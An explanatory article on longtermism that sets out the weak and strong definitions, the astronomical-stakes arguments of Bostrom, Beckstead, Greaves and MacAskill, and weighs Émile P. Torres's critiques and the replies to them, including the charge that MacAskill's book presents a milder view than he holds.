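# Émile P. Torres and other critics on whether longtermism's public message hides its stronger claims

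## Weak and strong longtermism, and the argument from vast numbers

Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy about how much the distant future should influence what people do now. Weak longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argues that longtermists present the weak form to the public while acting on the strong one, and that the case for the strong form depends on the enormous number of people who might one day exist.

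The view grew up inside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good, and to act on it. Much of its early work concerned global poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer had long argued, as the British magazine Prospect recounts, that someone's living on the other side of the world is no excuse for tolerating their suffering. Groups such as GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar, turned that thought into advice on where to give. Part of the movement then turned towards existential risk, meaning a risk that would end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. The philosopher Nick Beckstead made that move himself. He had directed research at Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and spent a summer at GiveWell. By the time of an interview with Muehlhauser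 (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he had joined the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Nick Bostrom studied existential risk. (One career shows the direction of the move, not its size.)

### Two definitions, one word apart

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of EA's founders, proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. He first used it for the view that the most important thing about our actions is how they affect the very long-run future. In 2019 he used the word on its own for a weaker view, partly because he expected more people to accept it. He proposed a three-part definition: people who live at future times matter just as much morally as people alive today, society currently favours the living, and we should act to correct that. In November 2021 he reduced this to one claim, that "positively influencing the longterm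 future is *a* key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key moral priority.

The weak wording persists almost unchanged in the introduction to the academic collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), though the first essay after the introduction defends the strong view.

That essay began as a working paper. Its 2021 version, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), splits the strong view into a claim about value and a claim about duty. The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (starting about a hundred years from now), and does much more good there than in the near future. The claim about duty is that people ought to choose on that basis. To get from value to duty, *The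 Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses a principle that many non-utilitarians could accept: if one option has much better effects than the rest and requires little extra sacrifice, you must take it.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill consider a donor who has $10,000 and wants to do as much good with it as possible. The donor could buy bed nets against malaria, which save a life for roughly $4,000, saving two or three lives in total. Or the money could go towards making human extinction slightly less likely. A weak longtermist can consistently buy the nets, because saving children from malaria may also be a key priority, and the weak definition includes no rule for weighing that against the long-term future. A strong longtermist will buy the nets only if they do more than the alternative for people living more than a century from now, and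 strong longtermists generally think they don't.

### From starlight to a priority

They think so because of the astronomical-stakes argument, which holds that so many people could live in the future that a tiny cut in existential risk outweighs almost any present benefit. The intuition behind it predates the calculations. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because killing everyone would also prevent all the history that might have followed.

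Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, assuming it has about 10¹³ stars that could each support ten billion people. With digital people, conscious minds that would run on computers, the figure was about 10²⁹ a second. He concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay would therefore lose only a small fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He reckoned that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. For "standard utilitarians", who want the greatest possible total of wellbeing, reducing existential risk should therefore be "priority number one, two, three and four". He thought that people with other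 moral views might reach a weaker conclusion.

Ten years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, showed that the argument works without space colonisation. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. He added a version with 10⁵² digital lives but miscalculated the result, which should be ten billion times larger than the figure he printed. The error doesn't weaken his conclusion, because a factor of ten billion hardly matters with populations that large. The resulting policy is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which Bostrom called a rule of thumb at best, because there are other moral ends.

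Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, counted years instead of people. He gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it got that far, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Together these give an expected future of at least ten billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10,000 years of civilisation, which he judged at least a hundred times better than making the present century go twice as well. Beckstead acknowledged that his arguments were speculative and that he had no great confidence in the thesis. He also thought that preventing catastrophe was only one way to act on it, since a small but lasting improvement in something like human values might do as much good.

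Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Humanity may last a very long time, so the expected number of future people, N, is enormous.
2. Each of those lives would matter as much as a life today, and it is good that such lives come to exist.
3. The value of an uncertain option is its expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up.
4. So cutting the probability of extinction by p is worth p × N lives.
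5. Some things people could pay for now would cut that probability by enough to make p × N far larger than the number of lives the same money could save today.
6. So those things do far more good than almost any present benefit.

### Where one could get off

The premise philosophers dispute least is that future people count as much as present people. Beckstead borrows an example from Parfit in which somebody buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either in 10 years or in 110. A discount rate of 5% a year would make the later injury a hundredth as bad, which seems absurd because the injury is the same. But economists often discount the future, and even a small rate defeats the argument. At 1% a year, a case Greaves and MacAskill consider in their 2019 draft, everything after the first century accounts for little more than a third of the total value, even if the future never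 ends.

Far more people reject the claim that it is good to add happy lives. On a person-affecting view, we have moral reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. Nobody misses out by never being born, so extinction is terrible for those it kills but no loss to the trillions who would have followed. Bostrom applied this view to his own argument. If none of the six billion people alive when he wrote would see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a harm in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else. Beckstead answers that strict person-affecting views are obviously wrong about extinction, since they imply that a future full of flourishing people is, in itself, no better than an empty one. That will persuade people who already share the intuition.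 Greaves and colleagues argue instead that anyone with a person-affecting view should still be a strong longtermist, because we can also affect how well future people's lives go.

A 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Ranking options by expected value seems harmless in ordinary cases like this, but it also lets a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh the certainty of a large one, and it is hard to say where this should stop. Beckstead found that the simplest assumptions behind his thesis lead to what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any finite good. He also found that rejecting fanaticism means giving up other principles that seem obvious, and he offered no solution. Greaves and MacAskill relax most of their assumptions and find that the argument survives, but they concede that it may depend on this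 treatment of very small probabilities.

We also have to be able to affect the far future. Most effects of what we do seem to fade or become unpredictable within decades. Greaves and colleagues reply by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy green, where no single gust matters for long until the ball drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and another, perhaps, is a world that a dictator or a badly designed artificial intelligence controls for good. If we can change the odds of falling into one, our influence does not fade. Longtermists can therefore aim at more than preventing extinction, and MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues for work on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

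### The price of a hundred dollars

Greaves and colleagues offer a deliberately cautious estimate of N. They assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain 10¹⁷ people. At a 0.1% chance, the expected number is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill use the same figure as their lowest estimate, 10¹⁸ as an intermediate one, and 10²⁴, which includes space settlement and digital people, as their main one.

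At $4,000 a life, $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives. To match that, $100 spent on preventing extinction must cut the risk by 0.025/N. This is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one chance in four thousand trillion, if N = 10¹⁴, and ten billion times smaller, or 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶, if N = 10²⁴. The table compares these thresholds with Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for actual projects and the cuts in risk those estimates imply.

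| Use of $100 | Cut in risk | Lives if N = 10¹⁴ | Lives if N = 10¹⁸ | Lives if N = 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| NASA's asteroid survey, to 2012 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 10⁻¹² | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

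On the main estimate, every longtermist option beats bed nets by a factor of at least ten million. On the cautious estimate, nets beat the remaining asteroid work and narrowly beat the pandemic work. NASA's asteroid survey still beats nets, but that money has already been spent. The remaining option is work on AI risk, for which Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that a billion dollars, well spent, would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. So a reader who won't count on space settlement or digital people has to rely on a guess about AI instead.

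Two estimates for asteroid defence show how uncertain these figures are. Greaves and colleagues cite a proposal for a $20 billion deflection system that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At N = 10¹⁴, they get a cost of $400 per life, a tenth of the cost with nets. The table's row for finding the remaining asteroids implies more than $3 million per life at the same N. The projects differ, and so do the assumptions about how likely a big impact is and whether it would kill everyone. But two of the same philosophers worked on both estimates in the same year, and the results are thousands of times apart. At N = 10¹⁴, that gap determines whether asteroid defence saves lives more cheaply than nets. At N = 10²⁴, both projects cost far less per life than nets despite the gap, so Torres is right to scrutinize the size of the population.

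The comparison also assumes that bringing a new person into existence is as good as saving someone who already exists, and that future lives will be good on average. N has to allow for later disasters, since stopping an asteroid this century doesn't help people whom a plague next century would keep from being born. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the long-run effects of nets, though they accept that nets might turn out to be the best thing for the far future, which they doubt. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, $100 of AI work saves about 0.008 lives on their figures, a third of what nets achieve, which would still make it a respectable but ordinary cause.

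A result about the next $100 also doesn't settle how to spend the whole budget. Greaves and MacAskill note that their case depends on how little the world now spends on these problems, and they aren't sure it would hold if the best projects already received a tenth of the world's income. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of strong longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive one is plausible.

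### The case in MacAskill's book

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the book that took longtermism to a general audience, MacAskill makes a much gentler argument. He says that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can improve their lives.

To argue that future people count, he retells the story of the broken glass, this time as a bottle dropped on a hiking trail. He says it makes no difference whether a child cuts herself on it next week or in a hundred years. He asks only that future people matter significantly, and accepts that people may give extra weight to family, friends, fellow citizens and those who have done something for them. He supposes that humanity keeps its present population and lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species. That gives eighty trillion people still to come, ten thousand for each person now alive. He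 also mentions that humanity might spread to the stars, but says that a precise estimate is neither possible nor necessary.

His leading example of improving future people's lives is clean energy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so emitting less of it helps people thousands of years from now. It also helps people today, because air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million of them a year, and he thinks the gain in health would justify a rapid switch by itself. He calls this a proof of concept for longtermism, and argues that improving moral values, governing artificial intelligence, preventing engineered pandemics and avoiding technological stagnation matter at least as much. Clean energy is an easy case, though, because it helps both present and future people, so the donor with $10,000 doesn't have to choose between them.

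The book defends the weak version, and its three sentences don't imply that that donor should stop buying nets. In 2019, MacAskill had listed the assumptions that would lead from the weak version to the strong one: a life is worth the same whenever someone lives it, the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, impartially counted, we should judge uncertain options by expected value, and the future is big and we can affect it. He wrote that anyone who accepts all of these should be a strong longtermist.

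## Torres's 2021 essays and the dispute over what longtermists believe

Torres was still a longtermist in 2017, when they published a book defending the general idea. In 2021 they called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world". They set out their objections in a self-published mini-book and then in two magazine essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, July 2021) and *Against longtermism* (Aeon, October 2021). Current Affairs introduced Torres as an intellectual historian and a prominent public critic in a later interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023).

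### The argument of the essays

Torres starts by separating longtermism from long-term thinking. Many people believe that society is short-sighted and that future generations matter as much as we do. Torres says longtermism goes far beyond that, because its core is the duty to fulfil humanity's "potential". In Current Affairs, they say this involves subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species, colonising the universe, and creating an enormous population of digital people. In Aeon, they reduce the list to three components: transhumanism (using technology to take people beyond present human limits), expansion into space, and a moral view close to total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of wellbeing.

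Torres describes a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who could live in our supercluster of galaxies. That share is ten billion people, so Torres argues that a longtermist should choose them. The same reasoning makes any disaster that humanity would survive seem minor. Torres imagines a climate catastrophe that cuts the population by 75% for two thousand years. On the cosmic view, Torres says, it would matter about as much as a stubbed toe at the age of two matters to a man of 90.

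If present suffering counts for so little compared with humanity's potential, almost anything might be justified for the sake of that potential. Torres illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Olle Häggström, in which the CIA tells the US president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A millionth of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives is ten billion, far more than Germany's population of about 80 million, so a president who trusts this arithmetic might bomb the whole country.

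This last step needs a further premise, that good enough consequences justify any means, which longtermists can reject. Beckstead explained early in his thesis that he used words like "important" and "better" to refer only to good and bad consequences, not to other moral considerations. Greaves and MacAskill don't assume consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make an act right or wrong. An employee of the Future of Humanity Institute, replying to the Aeon essay, added that bombing Germany might well start a larger nuclear war and so raise the risk of extinction. That reply answers this example, but one could easily invent another without such side effects.

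In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit points out that longtermist organisations warn against doing harm for good ends, and that Bostrom was among the first longtermists to caution against simply acting on expected value. She reports that Häggström, who supports longtermism, resents how Torres used his example, although Torres did tell readers that Häggström generally speaks well of longtermism. Häggström's worry was that politicians might take the expected-value calculations literally, and that worry applies even if no philosopher recommends doing so.

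Torres answered Balwit in *A Harmful Idea*, which reproduces her text with Torres's comments in between. Torres stopped before her section on limits to what longtermists may do, so the exchange is most useful on the quotations. Torres also complains that Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was defending her boss, Bostrom, which is a good reason to check what she says about his papers.

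### "Mere ripples"

The oldest disputed quotation comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He lists the world wars, plagues, earthquakes and Chernobyl, and says that although these events were tragic for those affected, even the worst look like "mere ripples" when one considers humanity as a whole. Torres infers that future disasters of the same size would also be ripples, and that on this view "we ought not to worry much about them".

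Bostrom was explaining that people handle existential risks badly because they learned to cope with dangers like wars and epidemics by trial and error, and nobody can learn from extinction that way. Shortly before, he had divided global disasters into "endurable" ones, from which humanity could recover, and "terminal" ones. He wrote that calling a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". One of his examples of an endurable disaster is a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, which he says would be extremely horrible. So he had already rejected the conclusion that Torres draws.

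The sentence that follows Bostrom's "ripples" remark is harder to defend. He writes that these catastrophes haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. This claim concerns suffering as well as the survival of the species, and it supports Torres better than the famous phrase does.

Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a collapse from which civilisation could recover: "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit quotes the next line, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replies that these words have almost no influence on Bostrom's thinking, whereas "existential risk" has a great deal. In other words, Bostrom may deplore both disasters, but his rule for choosing between them always favours preventing the existential one. Torres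 is right about Bostrom's priorities, but this doesn't show that Bostrom thinks the smaller disaster hardly matters.

The argument about climate change involves the same confusion. In Current Affairs, Torres writes that on the longtermist view "we shouldn't be too concerned" even if billions die, as long as enough of civilisation survives to fulfil its potential. Balwit replies that longtermists do care about climate change, and that some study it and donate to fight it. She says they put more into other risks partly because those get less attention. By her figures, philanthropists spend $5–9 billion a year on climate, while all longtermist causes together receive about $200 million. Torres answers that they never accused longtermists of not caring at all. That is literally true, but "shouldn't be too concerned" comes close to that accusation, as does the phrase "insouciant attitude" in the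 Aeon essay.

Torres can show that some leading longtermists rank climate change low. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence. These are empirical estimates, which someone who cared only about people alive today could also accept. Longtermism affects how much worse one thinks it would be to lose everyone than to lose billions.

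### "Priority number one, two, three and four"

When Torres quotes this line from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, they leave out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit says that Bostrom was working out what follows from a theory he doesn't hold.

Torres answers that they were criticising the view Bostrom set out, whatever he privately believes, and that total utilitarianism drives that view anyway. They cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who told an EA conference that hedonistic total utilitarianism offers the simplest case for caring about the long-term future. By contrast, Torres says, a contractualist, who asks what we could justify to each person, would see no loss in people never coming into existence.

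These are reasons to discuss the condition, and both essays should have included it next to the quotation. Torres had already pointed out in their mini-book that most moral philosophers aren't total utilitarians, so omitting the condition makes advice for a minority look like advice for everyone.

Torres had better evidence in a 2013 text, where Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone moved by impersonal concern for humanity. Bostrom still assumed that the value of lives adds up, but he didn't restrict the claim to utilitarians. He also warned against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres says this means projects such as relieving global poverty and animal suffering, though Bostrom names neither. Peter Singer had read Bostrom the same way in 2015 and called the language harsh. This interpretation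 is natural, since those are the main rival causes within EA, but the Aeon essay doesn't separate it from Bostrom's own words.

Some later work on longtermism interprets Bostrom much as Torres does but disagrees with Bostrom. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, credits him with suggesting that a strong longtermist should focus solely on existential risk, restores the condition about utilitarians, and argues against his rule. So Torres has good grounds for attributing the idea to Bostrom, but weaker grounds for attributing it to longtermists in general.

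### Lives in rich and poor countries

The third quotation has caused the most anger. Beckstead wrote in his thesis that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller "ripple effects" than saving lives in rich ones, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. He said the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, but he now found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal. Torres quotes the passage at length and introduces it as a claim that "we should actually care more about people in rich countries than poor countries".

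Beckstead's claim was narrower. In his thesis, "important" refers to consequences, and he set aside questions of justice and special obligation. Balwit adds that Beckstead regards the lives as equally valuable. The comparison also assumes that other things are equal, which they are not. If saving a life costs a hundred times as much in a rich country, a donor would have reason to pay for it only if its ripple effects were more than a hundred times as large. Beckstead's own giving was consistent with this. While writing the thesis, he donated thousands of dollars to fight global poverty from an income of about $20,000 a year, and he had founded the first American group of Giving What We Can.

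Torres praises the donations but says they are beside the point. Torres argues that a theory has gone wrong if it tells us even in principle to put people in rich countries first, just as a theory that told us to kill babies would have gone wrong even if there were always some practical reason not to. Balwit objects that Torres took three sentences from a 198-page thesis. This doesn't refute Torres's argument, because those sentences apply the thesis's argument to a real choice, and they follow if the guess about ripple effects is correct.

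Still, any theory that counts side effects will sometimes rank one rescue above another. A hospital may vaccinate its nurses first in an epidemic because they will save other people, and few would say that it cares more about nurses. Beckstead's argument differs in the size of the side effects. When they last for millions of years, they can outweigh the value of the life saved, which favors people who happen to live in productive economies. People who find that repugnant have an objection to strong longtermism that added context cannot remove.

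Torres then draws two conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. They say that Greaves has "explicitly endorsed this view" as well, and cite a 2020 interview. In the quoted passage, Greaves says there is a clear place for moving resources from the affluent West to the global poor, but that longtermist thought suggests "something else may be better still". She is comparing help for the poor with some other way of doing good, and says nothing about saving people in rich countries instead.

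Torres also says that longtermism supports white supremacy as the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley defines it. Her definition covers systems that keep white people privileged, whether or not anyone believes in racial superiority. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to the mini-book, grants that longtermists may fund scientists or charities in rich countries, but says that the intended beneficiaries are future generations. This reply addresses motives, while Ansley's definition concerns effects. To show those effects, Torres would need to show where the money went. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres says that EA is moving away from global poverty, which would matter a great deal to the poor, but they offer only one example and a memory of seeing statistics.

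### Whose longtermism?

The main complaint in many of the replies is that Torres has described somebody else's view. The Future of Humanity Institute employee thought that Torres's real target was a brand of technological utopianism, and noted that Torres explained longtermism through Bostrom and Beckstead without using MacAskill's definitions. The employee also conceded that some early and well-known longtermists had given the utopian ideas too much prominence. The respondent to the mini-book went further, accepting many of the criticisms of Bostrom but arguing that they don't apply to Ord, Greaves and MacAskill.

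Torres replies that they had named their targets as Bostrom and the recent work of Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. These four are among longtermism's best-known philosophers, so it is reasonable to judge the view by them, but not to assume that everyone who uses the word agrees with them. Only some of Torres's criticisms apply to Ord, Greaves and MacAskill.

The respondent says that the case for longtermism doesn't depend on digital people or space settlement, because trillions of people could still live on Earth, and that it doesn't depend on absurdly small probabilities either. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, and the respondent thinks good policy might cut existential risk by 1–10%. This is a substantive reply to the complaint that longtermists chase one chance in a trillion. It is a weaker defense of Greaves and MacAskill, whose main estimate includes digital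 people and space settlement.

Torres is right about how much Bostrom builds into "potential". They describe a world of small green communities where everyone is friendly, owns a kitten and watches the sunset until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and say that it would count as an existential catastrophe. It would by Bostrom's 2013 definitions, because humanity would never reach "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible control over nature. He notes that a catastrophe in his sense needn't be bad all things considered, though he expects that most would be. Ord, unlike Bostrom, wants humanity to spend a long period deciding what it values before it does anything irreversible, and the respondent says that people who then chose to stay on Earth as they are wouldn't necessarily have destroyed their potential. But Ord also writes that keeping humanity as it is forever "may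 also squander our legacy", so he leaves the question open but leans towards change.

The most important disagreement is about people who might never exist. Balwit introduces longtermism with the weak definition and the claim that future people have moral worth. Torres calls this very misleading, but blames the view's "leading evangelists" more than Balwit. Torres says most readers will take it to mean that whoever lives in the future matters as much as we do. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill also consider it a loss if people who could have lived never do.

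To illustrate the difference, Torres imagines Joey, who hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in a thousand years, and Suzy, who invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If only total wellbeing matters, and both acts reduce it by the same amount, then they are equally bad. Hardly anyone who agrees that future people have moral worth would expect to be committed to that conclusion.

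Balwit in effect confirms Torres's reading. She says "potential" refers concretely to the billions of people who won't get to exist if we go extinct. She asks us to imagine that everyone on Earth turns out to be sterile, and thinks this would be bad partly because nobody would be around later to enjoy music or a joke. Torres answers that nobody mourns Jack, a man who could have been born two decades ago and wasn't. They disagree about whether it is a loss when possible people never exist, but they agree that longtermism counts it as one. Balwit's other main example, a surveillance state that nobody can ever overthrow, doesn't depend on that claim, because such a state would harm people who will live anyway.

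Torres uses the word "longtermist" in two senses, which shows how easily it can be misunderstood. In *A Harmful Idea*, they first say they would call themself a "longtermist", though not of Bostrom's kind, and later say they are not one. In the first case the word means someone who cares about the long term, and in the second it means someone who thinks it is a loss when possible people are never born. In 2022, Torres based an accusation about longtermism's marketing on the difference between these meanings.

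### TESCREAL

Torres later extended the criticism to related movements. Torres and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, coined the label TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists are a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better. Torres describes these movements together as a new secular religion whose followers hope to build heaven themselves.

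The label does identify assumptions that outsiders might miss. Some effective altruists want to slow technology down, while "effective accelerationists" want to speed it up. Farsight, a magazine about the future, traces their quarrel to a shared idea that technological progress will either fulfil or destroy humanity's long-term potential. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both expect AI to determine much of what happens to us.

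The objection is that people can share the premises of a debate without sharing an ideology, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Some effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman, and some work on preventing pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary to malaria nets. Anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within 30 years has enough reason to work on preventing that, even if they give no weight to future digital people.

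The label also makes Torres's claims harder to check. The 2021 essays quoted particular philosophers, so readers could look up the passages and see where Torres had interpreted them correctly. The hopes of extropians or cosmists are poor evidence of whether MacAskill holds stronger views than he wrote in his book.

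## The charge that the mild version was chosen for its appeal

In the summer of 2022, while MacAskill was promoting *What We Owe the Future*, Torres wrote two articles about longtermism for the magazine Salon. In August, Torres (2022), in *Understanding "longtermism"*, called longtermism a "quasi-religious worldview" and defined it by its vision of a far future that could hold so many digital people that one of our most important duties is to bring as many of them as possible into existence. In September, Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, argued that longtermists keep this vision from the public and advertise something much milder.

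Drawing partly on Torres, Reich and Manuali reached a similar verdict in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, their review of the book for the journal Democracy. They aren't enemies of effective altruism. They praise its work on poverty, and Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, sat on GiveWell's board for six years.

The charge has four premises:

1. Leading longtermists hold the strong view.
2. They offer the public the weak one.
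3. They chose the weak one because more people would like it.
4. The parts they leave out are what lead to their conclusions.

If all four are true, longtermists are misleading their readers.

### Concealing, omitting and playing down

An author conceals a view by trying to stop readers from learning of it. Good evidence of this would be a false denial, a private message that contradicts the public line, or an instruction to keep quiet. An author omits a view by leaving it out of a text where readers would expect it. Anyone can check for an omission by reading the text, but an omission isn't evidence of motive. An author plays a view down by putting it where few people will look, and the evidence is its position and how much space it gets.

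Torres lists "concealing potentially off-putting aspects of their worldview" among longtermists' methods. Reich and Manuali waver on whether to allege deception. They write that the book leaves strong longtermism "hidden from view—though not disavowed", which sounds like playing it down, but they also say that putting public relations first can lead to an attempt to deceive the reader.

### Who holds the strong view

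According to Torres, MacAskill said that he was most "sympathetic" to the strong view and that it was "probably right". Torres mentions this while discussing the 2019 forum post in which MacAskill proposed his definitions, but neither phrase is in that post. The likely source is Samuel (2022), *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, which Vox published four days before Torres's second article. Samuel interviewed MacAskill and quoted him as saying "sympathetic", but "probably right" is Samuel's paraphrase, which Torres put in quotation marks. The substance is the same, and MacAskill's statement is the best evidence for the first premise. But it fits badly with concealment, because he made it to a journalist from a large news site while he was promoting the book.

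A year earlier, David Manheim had named Ord and MacAskill as typical strong longtermists in *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site. Both corrected him in the comments. Ord wrote that he didn't think he was "a proponent of strong longtermism at all", at least as the 2019 draft defined it. He compared longtermists to environmentalists, who needn't think only the environment matters. MacAskill agreed with the comparison and said his next book would not defend the strong view, which isn't the same as rejecting it. He added that philosophers write articles to make a forceful case, not to convey every doubt, and that Greaves "really doesn't know whether she buys strong longtermism". She is unsure how much a given amount of money can reduce the risk of extinction.

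Greaves acts on the argument even though she is unsure of it. She told Samuel that she feels awful walking past a homeless person and supporting longtermist causes instead, but that she thinks this is the right thing to do.

Some other commenters on *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* held the strong view. One thought that longtermist work might be a thousand times as cost-effective as other work, and valued charities for the poor and for animals mainly because they help effective altruism, for example by drawing in people who later turn to longtermist causes. Another had seen no compelling defence of hedging between moral views, and so wanted a less contentious version "that we would be willing to stand behind in public". That is close to what Torres describes, although the commenter said it publicly. So the first premise is true of MacAskill, with a "probably" attached, and of some ordinary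 members. It is false of Ord, on his own account, and Greaves is undecided.

### What readers of the book could find

Reich and Manuali themselves supply the main evidence against concealment. They report that MacAskill gives both definitions in an appendix and acknowledges there that the book departs from the strong one, though they complain that he doesn't properly explain why. Few readers study appendices, so it is fair to say that he plays down the strong view.

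The main text makes stronger claims than its three-sentence summary. In it, MacAskill argues that adding happy lives is good, which is the step in the astronomical-stakes argument that many people reject. In a passage Samuel quotes, MacAskill writes that if people's lives go well enough, a civilisation that is "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good", and he uses this to make a moral case for settling space. By that point, readers have seen most of the strong view's premises, but not its conclusion.

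Nor do longtermists reserve the weak definition for outsiders, since Greaves and colleagues use it in their collection for academics.

### Why MacAskill preferred the weak definition

In the 2019 post, MacAskill gave two reasons for choosing the weak definition. He wrote that the weak view appeals to much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, whereas the strong view is unintuitive even to its supporters. He also thought that longtermists would achieve most of what they wanted if people came to see the long-run future as one important priority and acted on that. Torres quotes both reasons and concludes that MacAskill picked the weak definition "essentially, for marketing reasons".

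He had two more reasons. People often take effective altruism to mean utilitarianism, and he worried that without an agreed definition "longtermism" would similarly come to mean the strong view. The other reason, which Torres, Reich and Manuali all leave out, was the kind of philosophy he wanted longtermism to be. Feminists, he pointed out, say that women's rights are important, not that they are always the most important thing. The philosophies he could think of that do put one thing above all others were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, and he wrote that these "aren't the sort of philosophies I want to emulate".

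This goes beyond marketing, because it suggests that he thought the strong view would be a bad basis for a movement. He was still worried in 2022, when he told Samuel that the idea of powerful people taking his arguments too far "terrifies me". But if he already thought in 2019 that the strong view was probably right, he had decided it was better for the public to believe only part of what he believed.

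Torres would have found better material in the comments under the post than in the passages in Salon. Several readers asked MacAskill to soften the claim that future people matter just as much as people today. He refused, because he wanted to exclude economists who discount the future by something like 1.5% a year. But he added that he would be most swayed by the thought that a softer version "would capture a lot more people". A survey he had run with a colleague suggested that his wording was already popular. Another reader warned that people tend to agree with statements of that kind whatever they think. MacAskill accepted this, but said that people's endorsement was still the right test for a definition. A third reader anticipated Torres, warning that longtermists might make bold claims for particular projects and, when challenged, retreat to the harmless statement that future people matter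 equally.

However, MacAskill rejected a definition that would have been even easier to accept. Greaves had suggested that longtermism could mean that an outcome is equally valuable whenever it happens. MacAskill objected that somebody could agree with this and do nothing about the future. Reich and Manuali argue that he watered his view down, and quote his remark that the word creates value if it "results in more people taking action". That remark comes from this same passage, where he was arguing for a definition that asks more of people.

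Much of Torres's second article concerns effective altruism's wider interest in its image. Members voted for the movement's name over alternatives such as "Effective Utilitarian Community". A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute advised them to avoid "needless controversy" and to win over influential people early. The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote a guide to dealing with journalists, though it also tells members not to oversell. These examples show that the movement cares about its image, as most charities and political parties do.

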